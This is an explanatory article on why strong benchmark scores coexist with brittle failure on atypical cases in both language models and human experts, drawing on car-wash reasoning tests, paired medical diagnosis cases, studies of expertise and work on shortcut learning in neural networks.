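# Why strong benchmark performance coexists with brittle failure in atypical cases

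## Typical cases, atypical cases and average scores

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when a case departs slightly from the familiar pattern. Artificial intelligence researchers use the word for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), which match or beat specialists on standard tests and then fail questions that look easier. The word is also used in research on human experts, whose lapses psychologists have studied since the 1940s. In both fields, the failures are concentrated in atypical cases. The usual cues point to the right answer in a typical case, but in an atypical one they are missing, misleading or arranged in an unfamiliar way.

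For example, someone who lives 50 meters from a car wash might ask whether to walk or drive there. They should walk if they are buying a gift card, but drive if they are washing the car, because the car has to be there. Distance is the usual cue in walk-or-drive questions, but here it gives the right answer only for the gift card.

The washing question started as a post on the social network Mastodon in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that the poster tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. The startup Opper then ran the question on 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials, according to *The Model Says Walk* (2026). Some people get it wrong too. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* mentions a control group of 10,000 people, and a forum post about the same test, *"Car Wash"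 test with 53 models*, puts their score at 71.5%. These are a vendor's figures for one viral question, so they show little more than that the failure was common among models at the time.

The gift-card version is needed because the answer "drive" is ambiguous. A model may give it because it inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it learned to recommend the car in questions like this. Only the gift-card version separates the two. *The Model Says Walk* found that in every open-weight model it examined (a model whose internal parameters anyone can download), the choice followed the same smooth function of distance whether or not the car was needed. The need for the car only shifted the curve by a roughly constant amount, and the one model that said "drive" did so because its whole curve sat lower. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) raises the same doubt about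 an earlier collection of such questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, where a correct answer could reflect either real inference or a cautious default. Paired cases, which are nearly identical but differ in one detail that changes the right answer, help distinguish these explanations.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of medical cases, each with a control version and an altered version. In one pair, a 22-year-old man who smokes has sudden knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a racing heart and low blood oxygen, and a relative of his once had a collapsed lung. In the control version, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is another one. In the altered version, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein (deep vein thrombosis), which points to a clot in the lung. The two versions are otherwise identical, and the model Chen and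 colleagues tested diagnosed a collapsed lung in both.

### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and developers usually report the result as one average score. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that this score means little unless it gives a good estimate of performance on related real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Its glossary also defines the two kinds of system discussed here. A large language model learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as writing, translating and summarizing. A reasoning model ("reasoning system" in the glossary) produces intermediate steps before it gives a final answer.

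The Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and prevents the solver from finding a better or correct one. The familiar cue or solution that does the damage is the lure: the 50 meters, or the relative's collapsed lung. Chen and colleagues turn the effect into something countable. A model exhibits it on a pair if it diagnoses the control case correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the altered case, where it is wrong. GPT-5 got 54.3% of the control cases right, and on 51.9% of those pairs it repeated the old diagnosis. It solved both members of only 15.8% of all pairs. (The control score is low partly by design, since Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom two diagnoses were almost equally probable.)

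This definition describes the model's behavior but not its cause. A model that repeats "collapsed lung" may have learned that a clot in the leg can travel to the lung but fail to use that fact when the lure is present (blocked knowledge), or it may never have learned the fact (missing knowledge). Both produce the same wrong answer and count equally toward the 51.9%. To tell them apart, the tester must also ask for the fact without the lure.

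### Four kinds of atypical case

The simplest kind of atypical case involves rare content, such as a disease, statute or species that the solver has seldom or never encountered. Failure on such a case usually points to missing knowledge. The medical pairs of Chen and colleagues cover 49 common conditions, so they do not test this kind of case, and the behavior of the same models on rare diseases remains unexplored.

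Another kind of atypical case pairs a familiar cue with decisive evidence against it. The car-wash question, for example, involves nothing rare, and everyone who has washed a car at a car wash has the knowledge needed to answer it, as does every model trained on the text such people write. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers for language models, was hardest in the categories where the obvious response would be right in most similar-sounding situations but is wrong in the one described. *BrainBench* attributes this to models having the knowledge but failing to activate it.

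*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct support for that explanation. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise and surround it with numbers that encourage calculation. Sometimes a model noticed the impossibility but went along with the request anyway. When the researchers took those cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The result is weaker evidence about cases in which a model never mentioned the problem.

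The third possibility is a familiar problem presented in an unfamiliar way, with content and rules unchanged. In an older example from Fodor's review, GPT-4 was given false-belief tasks, which ask what a character who has missed some event will think. It scored close to 100% on some versions and zero on two slightly different ones. The text around a question can matter as much as its wording. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short reasoning template led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer to the washing question in 100 of 100 trials. When the same template was placed inside two longer prompts like those companies use in products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Such long prompts are unfamiliar only relative to the test, since they are normal in deployed products.

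In the remaining kind of atypical case, the rules have changed, so a problem that looks the same as before has a different correct answer. An accountant faces this when a new tax law takes effect. The solver's experience is accurate about the past, but the more habitual it has become, the more the solver may have to unlearn.

Real cases mix these kinds (the washing question inside a long prompt combines two), but the distinction matters because success on one kind does not carry over to another, and may not carry over even within a kind. Wu and colleagues' traps all set a familiar cue against decisive evidence, but they come in four varieties. One involves a tool that lacks a property the job requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. Another involves a lookalike, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as money. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3% of the missing-property traps and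 63.1% of the lookalike traps, while GPT-5.5 avoided 52.8% and 46.4%. Opus 4.7 avoided more traps over all four varieties, 54.8% to 45.5%, so anyone who saw only those totals would pick the wrong model for a job where tools often lack a required property. The percentages do not indicate everyday failure rates, because Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail.

### What an average hides

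The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever a benchmark mixes typical and atypical cases. Suppose a share *p* of the cases is atypical. The average score is then

average = (1 − *p*) × (score on typical cases) + *p* × (score on atypical cases).

When *p* is small, the second term adds little to the average score. In a hypothetical comparison, system A is nearly perfect on typical cases but poor on atypical ones, while system B is slightly worse than A on typical cases but does well on atypical ones.

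| | Typical cases | Atypical cases | Average, 5% atypical | Average, 20% atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 40% | 95.1% | 86.4% |
| System B | 95.5% | 85% | 95.0% | 93.4% |

On a benchmark with 5% atypical cases, A scores a tenth of a point higher than B. With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score near 95% by about 0.7 points either way, so the two systems look equal. But A fails 19 of the 950 typical questions and 30 of the 50 atypical ones, while B fails about 43 typical questions and 7 or 8 atypical ones. In a workplace where a fifth of the cases are atypical, B would score seven points higher than A.

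The ranking flips when atypical cases make up about 5.3% of the total, even if neither system changes. Whoever assembles the test therefore determines which system scores higher by choosing how many atypical cases to include, possibly without having thought about it. Chen and colleagues criticize existing medical benchmarks for typically using standard presentations, which amounts to setting *p* close to zero. A hospital that receives a whole region's difficult referrals has its own *p*, which cannot be known from any benchmark average.

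Reporting the two scores separately removes the problem, at least on paper. It then matters how many atypical cases stand behind the second score.

### How much a clean record shows

A system that passes 50 atypical cases out of 50 may still fail on others. Surgeons have likewise been tempted to treat operations as safe because they had not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses this problem with a rule of thumb called the rule of three, which it credits to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of *n* independent trials shows a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, which is 6% for 50 trials.

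The derivation is short. If the true failure rate is *r*, a single trial goes well with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent trials all go well with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely an unbroken run of successes. The largest rate still compatible with the run, allowing a 5% chance of error, is the one for which

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut for *n* above 30, but it is already close at *n* = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact answer is 14%.

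After fifty cases without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. It may well be zero, but the test cannot show that. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. If a benchmark draws its questions at random from work in which 5% of cases are atypical, it needs about 6,000 questions to include 300 atypical ones.

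The rule also assumes independent trials, and test sets often violate this assumption. Wu and colleagues kept up to five versions of each basic scenario. A model that passes one version will probably pass the others, so five passes are weaker evidence than five independent passes. Running the same question ten times, as Opper did, measures how consistent a model is on that question but adds no new cases. The ceiling also applies only to the kind of case tested, so 50 successes against misleading cues put no limit on the failure rate under changed rules.

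### The comparison with human experts

Doctors, like language models, pass examinations made up largely of clear cases, and the idea that good marks can conceal poor understanding predates language models. In *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991) studied how medical students understood central concepts of biomedical science. They found a substantial number of misconceptions, many of them oversimplifications, which often persisted after the students had encountered the correct information. They used the term "reductive bias" for the underlying tendency to understand complex material as simpler than it is, for instance by treating a changing process as static.

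Feltovich and colleagues attribute part of the problem to teaching and testing. Introductory courses present topics in isolation, show clear instances without the exceptions, and then ask students to reproduce the material in roughly the form they learned it. A student can do well on such a test with an understanding that will fail on a patient whose case is not clear-cut. The researchers wanted tests that target the known ways understanding breaks down. However, they studied students who were past the introductory stage but well short of expertise, so the findings do not by themselves show that experienced doctors' understanding is brittle.

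*The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) gathers evidence for three forms of brittleness in human experts. One is failure to transfer, where skill in one domain brings little advantage even in domains that seem very similar. Air-traffic controllers, who keep track of many aircraft at once, did no better than the general population at keeping track of shapes and colors. Surgeons' years of practice and number of keyhole operations did not correlate with their performance on a simulator of keyhole surgery. Another study in the review found that scores on training simulators were poor predictors of performance in the clinic, which is similar to the complaint that benchmark scores don't reliably predict performance in real work.

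Kilov's next form of inflexibility appears when the domain itself changes, and it corresponds to changed rules. When experimenters changed the rules of bridge, experts' performance fell more than novices' did. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that made an old rule on deductions obsolete. The last form appears when the domain stays the same but the expert faces a novel choice within it. Kilov includes the Einstellung effect here, citing chess players who miss a better solution because a familiar one has come to mind.

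Kilov treats brittleness as a matter of degree and expects it to differ between fields. Experts in one field may cope with new configurations but fail when the rules change slightly, while experts in another may do the reverse. The paper compares experts with brittle software, which appears reliable until it receives unusual data, but takes no position on what causes the human failures. It also concedes that some skills, such as reading, generalize widely, and that expertise in bridge has never required coping with arbitrary rule changes.

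One of the chess studies cited for the thesis poses a harder problem for it. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) found the Einstellung effect in experts, but stronger players were less prone to it.

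## Theories of why experts fail on atypical cases

An explanation of expert brittleness has to account for both the Einstellung effect in experts and its weakening among the strongest players. Psychologists have proposed two causes. Experts may lack knowledge because they understand the material too simply, so they fail on cases that depend on the complexity they neglected. Or they may have the knowledge they need, but a familiar answer comes to mind first and blocks it.

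### Forms of the reductive bias

Feltovich and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in how people understand concepts. They asked medical students to explain ideas that medical teachers considered important, many of them about the heart and circulation, and classified the students' errors by the kind of simplification that led to them.

A student with the static bias reasons about a changing process as if it were standing still. For example, cardiac output is the rate at which the heart pumps blood, measured as volume per minute, and when it rises, pressure in the veins falls. Students often concluded that the pressure must rise, because they reasoned about the higher rate as if it were a larger amount of blood. The similarity bias is the tendency to see things as more alike than they are. Students treated the density of blood as interchangeable with its viscosity (its thickness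 or stickiness), although viscosity adds to the resistance in a vessel, while density matters because the heart has to accelerate a mass of blood at every beat.

Other forms concern causes. Uniformity of explanation means applying a cause that explains part of a pattern to the whole pattern. Reduction of dimensions means explaining something by only one or two of the several factors it depends on. Both contribute to a mistake about heart failure that the researchers studied in detail. In compartmentalization, students keep apart ideas that only make sense together. Textbooks often cover the relation between pressure and blood vessel size in one chapter, and that between pressure and flow in another. Understanding what opposes blood flow requires both, but students tended not to combine them.

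Precompiled schema retrieval comes closest to describing what happens on an atypical case. A schema is a ready-made pattern of knowledge for a type of situation, and the student applies the same one to every case with the same name. High blood pressure, for example, may involve vessel resistance, vessel elasticity, blood volume or hormone balance, in combinations that differ between patients. Students relied too heavily on resistance. A student who always thinks of resistance will do well on patients whose condition it explains and badly on the rest.

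Simplifications like these can affect clinical judgment. One student considered a patient with severe vomiting and diarrhea. Vomiting removes acid from the body and diarrhea removes bicarbonate, which is a base, so the student concluded that "it's better to do both of them at the same time." The student assumed that the two losses cancel out and overlooked the water that the patient loses both ways.

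Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1992) point out in *Knowledge Acquisition for Application* that splitting a problem into parts or assuming that a new thing resembles a known one is often efficient when the material is simple and regular. A reductive understanding can therefore give the right answer on typical cases, but it fails when a case depends on a feature that the simplification removed.

### The heart-failure misconception

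In congestive heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, and many students misunderstood why. A muscle fiber contracts by means of tiny units containing two sets of filaments, one of which has arms that grip the other and pull. The force depends on how many arms can reach the other set, which is determined by how much the filaments overlap, and on how many arms are chemically switched on, which physiologists call activation.

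The students attributed heart failure to a loss of overlap between muscle filaments. They thought that when the heart becomes too large, its fibers stretch and the filaments slide apart until their arms can no longer grip. Spiro and colleagues instead attribute heart failure to insufficient activation. The muscle receives too little chemical stimulus and energy to do its job, and the heart enlarges because it is failing.

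Of 28 medical students interviewed, 18 gave the overstretching account in whole or in part. They included 7 of the 14 first-year students and 11 of the 14 second-year students, so another year of medical school had evidently not removed the error. With groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in four, so the figures do not establish that the extra year made the error more common. The students' main textbook on the subject gave the correct account and never mentioned overstretching.

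Spiro and colleagues trace the misconception to four component errors, each with its own encouragement from teaching.

| What students believe | What happens in the muscle | What encourages the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap explains a fiber's force at every length. | Overlap explains the loss of force at long lengths. At short lengths, the fiber reduces its own activation. | Textbooks draw the curve for a single level of activation. |
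| Heart muscle behaves like the muscle that moves the limbs. | Heart muscle shows no such decline at long lengths. In the laboratory, it tears or suffers damage first. | Courses introduce heart muscle with the curve for limb muscle. |
| The whole heart behaves like one long fiber. | The heart can hold much more blood with little change in fiber length. Activation supplies the extra force. | The curves for the heart and the fiber look alike, and textbooks again leave activation out. |
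| An enlarged heart fails because its fibers are too long. | The heart's structure limits stretching, and the heart adds new units so that each one returns to a more normal length. | Clinical teaching stresses enlargement as a sign of failure and covers the heart's adaptation separately. |

Each of the four errors makes the others easier to believe, so correcting one leaves three that make it plausible again. A student who thinks that heart muscle weakens at long lengths will expect an overfilled heart to weaken too. Some textbooks show a curve for the whole heart that dips at very large volumes. The dip appears because forced filling in the laboratory destroys the tissue, but it seems to confirm the student's belief about the muscle. The errors also share a theme of size (long fibers, large volumes, a big heart), which Spiro and colleagues argue gives the whole account a coherence that its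 parts lack.

Some of the simplification began in the laboratory. The standard curve for limb muscle came from frogs' hind legs. This muscle is large and easy to remove and mount, and British law on animal research did not count amphibians as animals. When researchers later wanted a similar curve for the heart, they used the muscle that controls the valves because it most resembles limb muscle, although it does not pump blood. They also used drugs to make it hold a contraction, whereas a beating heart only twitches. Each choice made the experiment practical, but together they made the two kinds of muscle look more alike than they are.

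The students often described activation correctly when Spiro and colleagues asked about it directly, but did not use it when explaining heart failure. A single misconception can thus contain both false beliefs and blocked knowledge, and a test that only checks whether students know about activation would miss the problem. In a related study of students who had just finished their course on the heart and circulation, scores on memory tests did not correlate positively with deep understanding or with the ability to apply the ideas to clinical tasks.

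### Predicting where understanding will break

Feltovich and colleagues also wanted to identify in advance the ideas that students would oversimplify. Their 1991 report lists eight dimensions on which an idea can be easy or hard:

| Easier to understand | Harder to understand |
|---|---|
| Concrete | Abstract |
| Discrete: separate steps or categories | Continuous |
| Static | Dynamic |
| Sequential: one thing at a time | Simultaneous |
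| Mechanical: traceable to particular parts | Organic: a product of the whole system |
| Separable | Interactive |
| Universal | Conditional: true only in some contexts |
| Linear | Nonlinear |

The prediction is that a misconception will be easier to adopt, and harder to dislodge, the further it lies toward the left-hand column compared with the correct idea. Heart failure fits this well. Overlap is easy to picture, and more overlap means more force, whereas activation involves many interacting chemical processes and works differently at different fiber lengths.

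Agreement with everyday intuition can also strengthen a misconception. For instance, students find it very hard to accept that stretchier blood vessels can increase the opposition to blood flow. Memorable examples and the word of an authority can strengthen a misconception too. People may also differ in how readily they simplify. Spiro and colleagues asked 60 medical students about their general assumptions about the world and learning, and found that 15 otherwise unrelated answers tended to go together. Some students consistently preferred the simpler view and others the more complex one.

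The researchers proposed the eight dimensions based on errors they had already seen. A stronger test would rate a new set of ideas first and then check whether students misunderstand the ones with the worst ratings.

Spiro, Coulson and colleagues (1988), in *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, developed this diagnosis into a theory of how people can learn to handle irregular cases. They argue that learners need several representations of the same idea, and practice using it in many varied cases, so that they can build an understanding to suit each new case instead of recalling a ready-made one. For example, teachers often compare the arms in a muscle fiber to a crew of rowers. This shows how the arms pull, but not what stops a fiber from stretching too far. Spiro and colleagues therefore add a comparison to the woven toy that tightens around the fingers when someone tries to pull them out, so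 that each comparison makes up for a fault in another. The theory implies that the variety of an expert's experience matters as well as its length, since a thousand similar cases give little practice in building a new understanding.

### From students to experts

Most of this evidence comes from students, and the heart-failure research includes little about experts. Some established cardiovascular physicians gave the overstretching account, which also appeared in a respected clinical cardiology textbook. These examples show that experts can hold the misconception, but Spiro and colleagues do not report how many do. A physician can also treat heart failure competently while being wrong about its cause inside the muscle fiber, so the error may not lead to bad decisions.

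Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson extended the argument about oversimplification to experts in a 1997 chapter. *Inflexibility of Experts* cites the chapter among several discussions of whether experts are flexible, and describes the earlier experimental evidence on either side as sparse and unconvincing. The chapter therefore does not settle how often experts oversimplify.

*Keeping it too simple* (Feltovich, Hoffman and colleagues, 2004) applies the reductive tendency, the tendency to oversimplify, to cognitive engineers, who design technology to support difficult mental work. These designers face the same kinds of complexity as the people they are trying to help, and may, for example, assume that a design principle that worked in one workplace will work in all of them. Robert Hoffman and his co-author David Woods regard the tendency as a necessary consequence of learning, because a person's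 knowledge of a field is always incomplete and therefore somewhat simplified. If so, expertise reduces the simplifications but never eliminates them, and experts remain vulnerable. This argument applies to any learner, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining simplifications cause many failures.

### Why the familiar solution comes first

Theories of memory retrieval can explain failure even when the expert's understanding is sound. They start from the idea that experts recognize situations. The psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to stored information that provides the answer. Chess masters, by one estimate, can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research on firefighting commanders, who usually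 considered a single course of action. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they saw a problem, and moved on to another only if they could not make it work.

An expert who mentally checks the first option that comes to mind can decide quickly and, on typical cases, is usually right. On an atypical case, however, the first option may be the wrong choice, and only the mental check can prevent the error. If that option works but is worse than another, even a careful check will approve it.

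Several theories explain which option comes to mind first. One is ACT-R, the psychologist John Anderson's general theory of cognition. It holds that a learner begins with facts about a task and gradually turns them into productions, rules that link a condition to an action. Practice merges simple productions into larger ones and strengthens those that have brought good results. A chess player who has won many games with a certain combination of moves will have a strong production for it, so the combination may come to mind in a position that only resembles the earlier ones.

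According to instance theory, which the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed in 1988, a beginner works out each answer by a slow general method, and every encounter with a problem leaves a trace in memory. On later problems, these traces race against the general method and one another, and the first to finish supplies the answer. As traces accumulate, one of them almost always finishes before the general method, even though an atypical case may require that method.

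According to chunking theory, experts store small groups of features, such as a few chess pieces in a particular arrangement, as units called chunks and connect them to suitable actions. Template theory adds that some chunks develop into larger structures with fixed parts and open slots, which the expert can quickly fill with details of the current case. Learning makes the stored patterns more specific. If they are specific enough, the expert may notice the unusual detail in an atypical case during recognition, before any deliberate check.

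An expert's knowledge may also be divided into parts that different contexts bring to mind, which is called knowledge partitioning. *Inflexibility of Experts* recounts a study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner in which expert bushfire fighters gave opposite predictions of how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which researchers presented the problem. Someone who saw their predictions in only one context could have thought they knew the subject well. This resembles the medical students' compartmentalization, except that the firefighters had apparently learned contradictory answers, while the students had failed to connect related ideas.

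### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through practice and clear, rapid feedback.

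Kahneman and Klein trust an experienced fire commander's intuition about a burning building more than a trader's intuition about a single stock. The building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but publicly available information gives almost none about the stock's future price, because the current price already reflects it. In some environments, experience can even reinforce an intuition that has no merit. They mention an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out and his predictions kept coming true.

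Even in a regular environment, experts may not meet the second condition for atypical cases. They see few such cases, so they may not learn the cues that distinguish them, even when those cues are valid. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structural supports. Physical laws still governed the building, but the firefighters' experience had not taught them what to expect from it.

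A professional can be an expert at one task and not at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An overall rating of such a person hides these differences, as a benchmark average does.

People cannot tell from their confidence where their expertise ends. Confidence often depends more on the consistency of the available information than on its quality, so weak evidence that all points the same way can leave people very sure of themselves. The heart-failure misconception consists of four errors that agree with one another. A student who holds all four may well feel more certain than one who holds a partly corrected version, although Spiro and colleagues did not report comparing students' confidence.

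Klein does credit experts with noticing when a case is strange. Some physicians realize that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein distinguish noticing an anomaly in a patient from confidence, which is a feeling about one's own judgment. The distinction suggests that experts will cope better with cases that look odd than with cases that look ordinary but contain one decisive exception, such as the altered medical cases of Chen and colleagues.

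### How brittleness should change with skill

*Inflexibility of Experts* argues on theoretical grounds that people should become more flexible with experience, because practice does more than strengthen habits. As chess players improve, their chunks capture finer details, so they notice smaller differences between positions. Grouping pieces into chunks also eases the limits on short-term memory, which leaves more capacity for looking ahead. A stronger player should therefore be more likely to recall the right move immediately, and more likely to find it by searching if a worse move comes to mind first. People can also keep control of automatic skills. Experienced typists, for example, can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error.

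Instance theory gives a more mixed prediction. Suppose that an expert has stored *f* instances of a familiar solution and *r* instances of a rare one, and that each instance is equally likely to win the race. The rare solution then comes to mind first with probability

*r* / (*f* + *r*).

With 90 familiar instances and 10 rare ones, the probability of thinking of the rare solution first is 10%. Ten times as much experience of the same kind makes these 900 and 100, and the probability is still 10%. The expert is faster than before, but just as likely as before to think of the familiar solution first.

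The chance of thinking of the rare solution at all does rise. If each rare instance has a 1% chance of coming to mind in the time available, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ʳ.

That is about 10% for 10 rare instances and 63% for 100. So even this simple version of the theory can explain why stronger players more often find a better move after seeing the familiar one. ACT-R allows a similar explanation, in which the familiar production is still the strongest, but in a very experienced player the rare one has also become strong enough to be available in time.

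*Inflexibility of Experts* reports that some of the very best players saw the better, less familiar move first, which neither explanation easily accounts for. Template theory can account for it, because a detail of the position can lead a player directly to the rare move, however often they have used the common one. The paper favors template theory, which its co-author Fernand Gobet helped develop, partly for this reason. It also acknowledges that the other two theories could explain the result with additional mechanisms.

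The reductive bias should weaken in experts who see varied cases that expose their simplifications, but persist in those whose cases never do, even after years of experience. Practice may not overcome knowledge partitioning either, since an expert can improve in each context without ever comparing them. In Lewandowsky and Kirsner's study, however, one senior expert solved the contradictory problem that had confused all the others. Kahneman and Klein argue that more experience brings more skill only where there are valid cues and good feedback, and that elsewhere it may bring only confidence.

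Some evidence from medicine fits the more hopeful view. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* compared fully trained emergency physicians with residents, who are still in specialist training. When the context of a case changed, the trained physicians changed how they set goals and how they reduced uncertainty, but the residents did not. Both groups adapted how they carried out their goals, though in response to different features of the context. This supports the idea that sensitivity to context develops late, after formal training. Some experts may never acquire it, however. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) lists as a principle of expertise that experts vary in how flexibly they approach new situations.

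The theories also apply better to some kinds of atypical case than to others. Finer patterns should help most when a familiar cue appears alongside decisive evidence against it, if the expert has seen such evidence before. They help less with rare content, for which the expert has few or no patterns. When the rules change, the stored patterns may be obsolete. *Inflexibility of Experts* does not count failures under changed rules against experts, because it treats bridge with new rules as a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a reasonable way to define expertise, but such failures can still harm people, such as the clients of an accountant who misapplies a new tax law.

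## Theories of why trained models fail on atypical cases

Theories of model failure can start from the training procedure because developers choose it, whereas psychologists have to infer how human experts acquired their habits. Training usually rewards a low average error over many examples, and a rule can achieve a low average while getting every atypical case wrong.

### From average error to a brittle rule

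A neural network, the kind of program behind language models and most image classifiers, has many adjustable numbers called parameters, which start random. In each training step, the network makes predictions for some examples, and a formula measures the average error of those predictions. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces this error.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule based on color works except on polar bears. A rule based on shape is almost always right but requires a more complicated computation. On a hypothetical training set of 500 swans, 450 brown bears and 50 polar bears, the color rule would be 95% accurate but would misclassify every polar bear.

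The network will tend to learn color first. Giving weight to bright pixels immediately improves its predictions for 950 of the 1,000 photographs. Recognizing a beak or a paw takes many parameters that help only in combination, so changing any one of them at the start does little. A network that uses color alone does best by giving every white animal a 91% chance of being a swan, because 500 of the 550 white animals are swans. Each swan then still pushes the estimate up by 0.09, and each polar bear pushes it down by 0.91. These totals cancel out (500 × 0.09 and 50 × 0.91 are both about 45), so the network can reduce its error further only by using another cue, such as shape.

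Whether the network goes on to learn shape depends partly on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learned rule as a way to compress the labels of the training examples. For *N* examples, its cost in bits is

total cost = (bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (bits per example that the rule leaves unexplained).

Their theory predicts that a network will use the rule with the lowest total cost. Suppose that the shape rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the color rule. The outcome then depends on how common polar bears are:

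| Share of polar bears | Score of the color rule | Bits per photograph that color leaves unexplained | Photographs needed before shape costs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.242 | about 4,100 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.071 | about 14,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.010 | about 96,000 |

The rarer the polar bears, the better the color rule scores and the more data it takes to replace it. In every row, the rule calls all polar bears swans, so it scores zero on atypical cases. It would misclassify nearly all photographs of bears from the Arctic.

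Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. The networks had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape or a color that often matched the answer. As the theory predicted, networks with little data relied on color and those with more data relied on shape. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

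More data did not always help, however. In another version, each image also carried one of many small watermarks that together predicted the answer better than the digit did. With enough data, the networks learned the watermarks and relied less on the digit, which made them more likely to fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks. The experiments used artificial images with clearly separated cues, so the exact amounts of data at which the networks switched cues are weak evidence about language models.

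### Shortcut learning and simplicity bias

The color rule is a shortcut, a rule learned from data that works on typical cases without depending on what makes the answer right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning." They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each gave the right answer. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the category.

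Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people wanted the network to use an object's shape rather than its position. A convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut because its design largely ignores where an object is. Which shortcut a model learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as its data.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and predicted pneumonia from how common it was there. Patients whose risk differed from the hospital's average were atypical cases for this rule, even if their lungs looked typical.

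Networks tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, and this simplicity bias helps explain which shortcuts they learn. Shah and colleagues trained networks on images made of two halves. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. When the researchers swapped the vehicles so that they contradicted the digits, the networks gave the same answers, still with high confidence. In a related experiment with artificial data, networks relied on a simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy instead of complex cues that allowed 100%. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately altered examples, did not reliably fix the problem.

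Later work has qualified the original finding. In the theory of Marty and colleagues, a simple cue loses its advantage once there is enough data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digit-and-vehicle images and found networks that did use the vehicle. But the bias persists in newer architectures. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes research on Transformers, the architecture of most language models, in which the bias was strong enough that researchers could construct noisy data sets the models failed to learn.

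Removing simplicity bias altogether could make networks worse, since it also helps them find general patterns instead of memorizing examples. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore examines how the bias's role differs between kinds of image task.

Language models can also learn shortcuts from grammar. For *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models on facts from several subject areas and gave each area its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts in the usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another area. The smallest, with 1 billion, fell from 93% to 42%, so greater size did not prevent the drop. The models did almost as well when an antonym reversed the meaning of the sentence as when a synonym preserved it. The training data linked grammar to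 subject much more strictly than ordinary text does. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of the same shortcut in models already in use, but the effect varied greatly between models and tasks.

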